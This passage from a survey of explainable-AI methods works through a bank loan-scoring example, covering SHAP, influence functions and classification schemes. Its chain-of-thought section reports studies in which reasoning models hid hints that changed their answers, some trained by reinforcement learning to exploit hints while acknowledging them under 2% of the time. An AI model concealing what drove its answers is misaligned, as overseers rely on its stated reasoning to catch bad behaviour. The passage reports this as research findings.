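If the bank wants to know what a higher income would do to an applicant's score, it can enter higher incomes and read off the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this simple approach comes with a guarantee once the question is precise. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of income, and the bank wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere in an interval of length $\delta$. With $n$ queries at random points in the interval, the probability of detecting such a change is at least

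$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The fraction arises because a bump of height $\varepsilon$ whose sides have slope $L$ is $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so a random query lands on it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. If the score changes by at most 5 points per 1,000 euros of income, and the bank is looking for a 1-point change within a 10,000-euro range, that probability is 0.04. A hundred queries then find the bump 98% of the time. The test never raises a false alarm when the score is constant.

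The number of queries rises steeply when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar question about ten pixels of a watermark would take about 20,000 queries. The bank would also need a trustworthy value for $L$, which is hard to get for a large network. But for one applicant and one or two features, querying is quick, and the result is a fact about the network. An outside auditor has another reason to check explanations this way, because a model's builder can deliberately make its explanations misleading.

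### Do explanations help people?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use common interpretability tools to find faults in a dataset and model. They planted several faults in 1994 census records used to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven participants explored the data and a trained model, six using plots of an additive model and five using SHAP plots for boosted trees.

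| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| A model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns recorded the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The model needed improvement, judging by 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

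Participants did best on the question about old data, which they could answer without looking at any plot. Everyone had one of the tools, so the experiment can't show how many faults they would have found without one. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many were inclined to deploy the model despite noticing suspicious features. Some were still inclined to deploy it when Kaur and colleagues showed them nonsensical explanations, though this was less common among experienced data scientists.

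The same trouble arose with additive models, even though their plots show exactly how the model works. An explanation can therefore be perfectly faithful and still be misunderstood, so training people to read the plots may matter as much as improving the methods.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations improve the decisions people make with advice from an AI about as accurate as they are. On tasks from three datasets, the advice improved people's accuracy, and people working with the AI could outperform both people and the AI working alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

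Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best team. In that situation, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong. The bank would face the opposite situation with newcomers who have no guarantor, because a loan officer may know more about them than the network does. An explanation that only makes the network's score more persuasive could then do harm. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a model's coefficients were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

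### Explanations as leads

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept most of this evidence. An explanation that isn't reliable enough to settle a question can still be useful if it suggests something people can check in another way. Querying a model directly works only when someone already knows what to ask, and an imperfect explanation can suggest what to ask.

When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a language fault, text descriptions of its activations led researchers to faulty training examples. The descriptions could have been wrong, but people could read the training examples for themselves. LIME's word lists for the newsgroup classifier were also leads that people could check.

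Such successes are good evidence that the methods can help developers, but they don't show how many other leads were false. That number matters less when checking a lead takes little work. Meloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements if it is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them.

The bank could use SHAP in this way. If the plots suggested that a short time in the job raises scores, staff could confirm this by changing that feature in a few hundred applications, then read the loan files to find out why. A rejected applicant can't check the explanation without the network and the files, so the bank would have to do so before giving a SHAP value as the reason for the rejection.

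## Methods that fit several categories, and other ways of sorting them

As Kim and Doshi-Velez warned, the categories overlap, even within single methods. For example, when a bank checks its loan files because of a SHAP result, it starts with a post-hoc method and ends up studying data.

### SHAP on a linear model

Take a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_kx_k$, whose features are independent. For someone who knows only the features in a group $S$, each of the others contributes its average:

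$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{k\in S}\beta_kx_k+\sum_{k\notin S}\beta_k\,\mathbb{E}[X_k].$$

Learning feature $j$ as well replaces $\beta_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ with $\beta_jx_j$ and changes nothing else, so

$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]).$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $S$, so the feature adds the same amount in every order. The Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all orders, so it is the same amount, $\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$.

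Suppose the average applicant earns 45,000, owes 12,000 and has spent six years in the job, which gives a score of 69 under the bank's original formula. The rejected applicant scored 46.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Applicant | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| Average | 45 | 12 | 6 |
| SHAP value | −5 | −6 | −12 |

The SHAP values add up to −23, which is 46 minus 69. A loan officer could have calculated these values by hand from the formula and the three averages. Because the post-hoc method only restates the intrinsic explanation for one applicant, its faithfulness doesn't need to be tested.

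But the averages come from the data, so each SHAP value depends on the choice of data as well as on the model. If the bank compared this applicant only with a group that averaged two years in the job, years in the job would get a SHAP value of 0 under the same formula.

The derivation also works for additive models without pair terms, where a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. The features have to be independent only for the conditional version of SHAP. When features are correlated, that version can contradict the formula by giving a nonzero value to a feature whose coefficient is zero, like the tax return in the earlier example.

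### One algorithm in two places

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source collection of eight explanation algorithms. One of them, ProtoDash, selects varied, representative records, much as MMD-critic does, and gives each a weight. The software lists it among the explainers of data, but the paper's lending example uses it to explain a single prediction post hoc. A loan officer who wants to check the model's approval of an applicant, Alice, uses ProtoDash to find similar people who were also approved.

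The algorithm works in much the same way in both cases, looking for records that resemble either the whole dataset or Alice. If it measures similarity without using the model's internals, the similar applicants are weak evidence of why the model approved her. They show that her approval is consistent with other decisions, but the model may have relied on something that the similarity measure gives little weight.

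Other algorithms in the collection are just as hard to place. BRCG, which learns a short set of rules, produces an intrinsically interpretable model when it is trained on the outcomes of past loans and a global surrogate when it is trained on a neural network's predictions. ProfWeight uses a neural network to reweight the training records, then retrains a simpler model on them to make it more accurate. Arya and colleagues class this as post hoc, although it works by altering the data and produces a readable model.

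### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution explains a trained model's output by the examples the model learned from. The direct approach is to remove an example, retrain and compare, but this takes a training run for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, the error that training minimises, on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters. Giving $z$ slightly more weight in training changes the loss on a test case at the rate

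$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ from the $n$ training examples changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The last gradient measures how the loss on $z$ changes with the parameters, and the first measures how the test loss changes with them. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. The parameters move less in directions where the curvature is greater.

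As a small example, suppose a model gives every borrower the same score $\theta$, with the loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$. Nine of ten past borrowers repaid ($y=100$) and one defaulted ($y=0$), so the best score is 90. The gradient for the default is 90 and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing the default would raise the score by 90/10 = 9, to 99, but retraining gives 100. With 1,000 loans in the same proportions, the predicted rise from removing one default is 0.0900, very close to the true 0.0901.

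The formula assumes that training has found the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential training pictures, the estimates closely matched the effects of actual retraining. A training picture's influence also differs from its resemblance to the test picture. One training picture of a 7 looked so unlike the test picture that it made the model less likely to recognise the test picture as a 7.

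Neural networks violate these assumptions, and the usual approximations can be poor. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data from a small image network and compared the predicted losses with the actual losses after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.25 for earlier methods and 0.96 for theirs. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, their method reached 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

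MAGIC calculates derivatives through every step of training, instead of approximating the training data's effect from the finished parameters. This requires a fixed starting point, a fixed data order, and a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. It also requires access to the whole training run, which an outside auditor rarely has.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether the examples with the highest influence are visibly related to the output. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then kept only the test cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores.

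| What the model had learned | Highest share of relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | 35% |

The figures are for the largest models and the best of three approximations. For "himself" and "herself", a simple keyword ranking found relevant sentences every time. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

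Such sentences may really have influenced the model, since it can learn something about Paris from text that never mentions France. So although MAGIC's correlations are strong evidence that it can predict the effect of removing data, they don't show that the examples it finds make sense to a reader.

Training-data attribution is post hoc because it needs a trained model, but its explanations consist of training data. TRAIBER.NRW's guide files it under data, whereas Arya and colleagues put influential training examples under local post-hoc explanation. If an accurate method traced a newcomer's high score to the guaranteed loans, the bank's staff could open those files and find the guarantors.

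### Models that explain themselves in words

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text mentions a known influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful account should mention it. The usual measure is

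$$\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched because of the hint}}.$$

Chen and colleagues ran this test with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn rewards, their explanations mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

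Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, and hints changed 10,276 answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. Young warns that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the higher figures don't prove that models have become more honest since Chen's study.

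A separate keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. The evidence is thin, because a final answer is usually much shorter and a keyword count can miss a paraphrase. But anyone who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

Even if models always mentioned the one influence that researchers planted, the rest of their stated reasoning could still be inaccurate or incomplete. An incomplete chain of thought can still help people notice bad behaviour, because that does not require it to be fully faithful.

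The explanations that language models write for their own answers are the hardest to place in the three-way division. A model produces its answer partly from the reasoning it has already written, so that reasoning can be part of the calculation. In tests on Claude models that Young describes, researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. A justification that the user requests after the answer cannot have influenced it, so it is clearly post hoc. Neither kind is intrinsic in the way the bank's formula is, because nobody can read the calculation that produced the words.

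### Readable models and separate explanations

Lipton's scheme has two parts, transparency and post-hoc explanation. The second covers texts, visualisations, local explanations and examples. The scheme suits someone deciding whether people can follow the model itself or need another method to help them, but it has no category for studying data before training. Murdoch and colleagues (2019) make a similar division between model-based and post-hoc interpretability, and split the latter into prediction-level and dataset-level methods. Dataset-level methods explain what a model has learned across a whole dataset, so despite the name they have little to do with data interpretability.

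Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, treat intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability as rival beliefs. The intrinsic view is that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the post-hoc view is that black boxes can be explained too. Madsen and colleagues find both unsatisfactory. They note that in many supposedly intrinsic neural networks only one part is constrained, and that companies often lack the expertise to build competitive intrinsic models. Post-hoc researchers have repeatedly proposed methods that others then discredited.

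They describe three alternatives. One is to train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. For example, an explainer might select a few words from a review, and the predictor would have to judge the review from those words alone. But in early versions, the explainer could select "the" for good reviews and "a" for bad ones, and the predictor could learn this code, so the selected words would explain nothing.

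The second alternative is to train a model so that the faithfulness of explanations is easy to measure. One test is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest. This is normally unreliable because the model was not trained on texts with missing words, the same problem that Hooker and colleagues found with images. Developers can make the test more reliable by including such texts in training, then search for the explanation that scores best on it. Researchers have done this with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2.

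The third is a model that explains itself, for which Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to ensure faithfulness.

Their case against intrinsic models is too broad for tabular data, where additive models can perform as well as black boxes. They accept that simple models such as linear regression will remain useful. Their first two alternatives don't fit neatly into the three-way division, because developers prepare the model for explanation during training but often use a separate procedure to produce the explanation afterwards.

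### Sorting by what an explanation is about

Arya and colleagues arrange methods in a tree of questions. Users first choose between a static explanation and an interactive one, such as a dialogue, and then decide whether to explain the data or the model. If they choose the model, they decide whether to explain a single prediction or the whole model. They then choose a readable model, a post-hoc method or, for single predictions only, a model that produces its own explanations.

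This order suits someone who knows what they want explained but not which methods exist. However, it puts LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations on the same leaf of the tree, as local post-hoc explanations in terms of features, even though only a counterfactual shows an applicant what to change. The tree does separate SHAP from a histogram, but few people would confuse those two.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether they attribute a model's output to the input's features, the training data, or components of the model such as neurons. They argue that this is the main difference between the methods, and that researchers in three separate fields have often used the same techniques under different names.

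| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove one item | covering part of an image | removing an example and retraining | causal tracing |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Derivatives | plain gradients | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Fitted linear model | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

Causal tracing alters a network's activations, then restores those of one component to see how much of the original output returns. Attribution patching estimates such effects from gradients. Datamodels are the methods most similar to LIME. Their coefficients predict an output from a list of ones and zeros that records which examples were in the training set. Each row of ones and zeros requires a whole training run, whereas in LIME it requires only one query to the model.

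The comparison also shows which weaknesses to expect. Removing one of two identical training examples may have little effect, just as removing one of the bank's two identical income columns does. In all three columns of the table, estimates from random samples vary between runs.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, don't fit their techniques. Their scheme also has no natural place for a histogram, because it starts from a model's output, and it treats a readable formula as just another model to analyse. But it separates three questions that the bank could easily confuse: which facts in an application lowered its score, which past loans trained the network to score it that way, and which parts of the network calculated the score.

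TRAIBER.NRW's fourth class, for language models, is defined by the kind of model, unlike the other three. Tracing a chatbot's answer to its training data therefore belongs both there and under data. This makes the taxonomy untidy, but the fourth class is still a useful reminder for a small company buying a chatbot to look for evidence beyond the model's own account of itself.

### Why LIME has so many labels

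Reviewers often disagree about how to classify a method. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Some listed LIME under surrogate models, and others listed it under "explanation by simplification" and feature importance. One taxonomy listed integrated gradients as a gradient method, and another listed it as a method of local perturbations.

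Speith traces much of this to four ways of building a taxonomy. Some reviewers sort methods by how they work, and others by what they return. A third group uses separate dimensions, such as ante-hoc or post-hoc and local or global. The rest mix all of these, sometimes listing "local" and "visual" on the same level even though a method can be both. LIME changes inputs, produces a surrogate model and gives each feature a number, so several labels are correct.

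Speith proposes three remedies:

- A combined taxonomy that describes each method along several dimensions, including timing, scope, how it works and what it returns. A method may have more than one value in a dimension.
- A searchable database of methods described in this way.
- Decision trees for choosing a method, with different trees for different fields and users. The same method could appear in several places.

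The database would probably help practitioners most, because they could search for the exact combination they need. But it would need constant updating and agreement on how to describe each method, and existing reviews differ on how to do that.

Schwalbe and Finzel tried to reconcile earlier surveys in a single taxonomy. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy covers the definition of the problem, the "explanator" that produces the explanation, and the measures for evaluating it. That makes it a good checklist for describing a method fully, but it doesn't identify which part of the description matters to a particular user, such as a loan officer.

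Paterakis and colleagues sort by stage of work, but use six components instead of three: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel through which people receive explanations. They add a set of 112 questions that users might ask. The six components can cover choices that data, intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability all tend to miss. For example, the rejected applicant might ask why the bank requires 50 points, which neither the loan records nor the scoring formula explains.

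### Is timing the right place to start?

| Scheme | Question it suits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Before, during or after training | What can we still do at this point in the project? | methods that use a model to study data, or data to explain a model |
| Lipton; Murdoch and colleagues | Can people follow the model itself? | problems in the data |
| Arya and colleagues | Which tool might suit this user? | differences between methods on the same leaf |
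| Speith; Schwalbe and Finzel | In what ways do two methods differ? | which difference matters for the task |
| Paterakis and colleagues | Which part of the project has nobody explained? | differences between methods for the same stage |
| Madsen and colleagues | What reason is there to think an explanation is faithful? | what the explanation is about |
| Zhang and colleagues | What should we attribute this output to? | readable models, and data without a model |
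| TRAIBER.NRW | What should a company consider for its kind of system? | overlap between the language-model class and the others |

Timing is a good first distinction when planning a project, because some options take more work later. The bank can easily add a column for guarantors before training, but adding it afterwards would mean retraining the model and testing it again.

When choosing an explanation, it is better to start with what someone wants to know. Questions about one score, the whole model and the source of a fault need different methods, even if people ask all of them after training. Arya and colleagues start by choosing between explaining the data and explaining the model. This is reasonable as long as choosing "model" then leads to a more specific question, such as what would change the score or which past loans influenced it.

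When a method is applied is also only a rough guide to how far its explanations can be trusted. SHAP is post hoc, but for a linear model with independent features, its values follow exactly from the model's formula. A concept bottleneck model is intrinsic, yet its predictions can depend on information other than its named concepts. For a method in any category, the bank should ask whether the explanation is the calculation itself, can be proved to follow from it, or is an estimate that someone still has to check.
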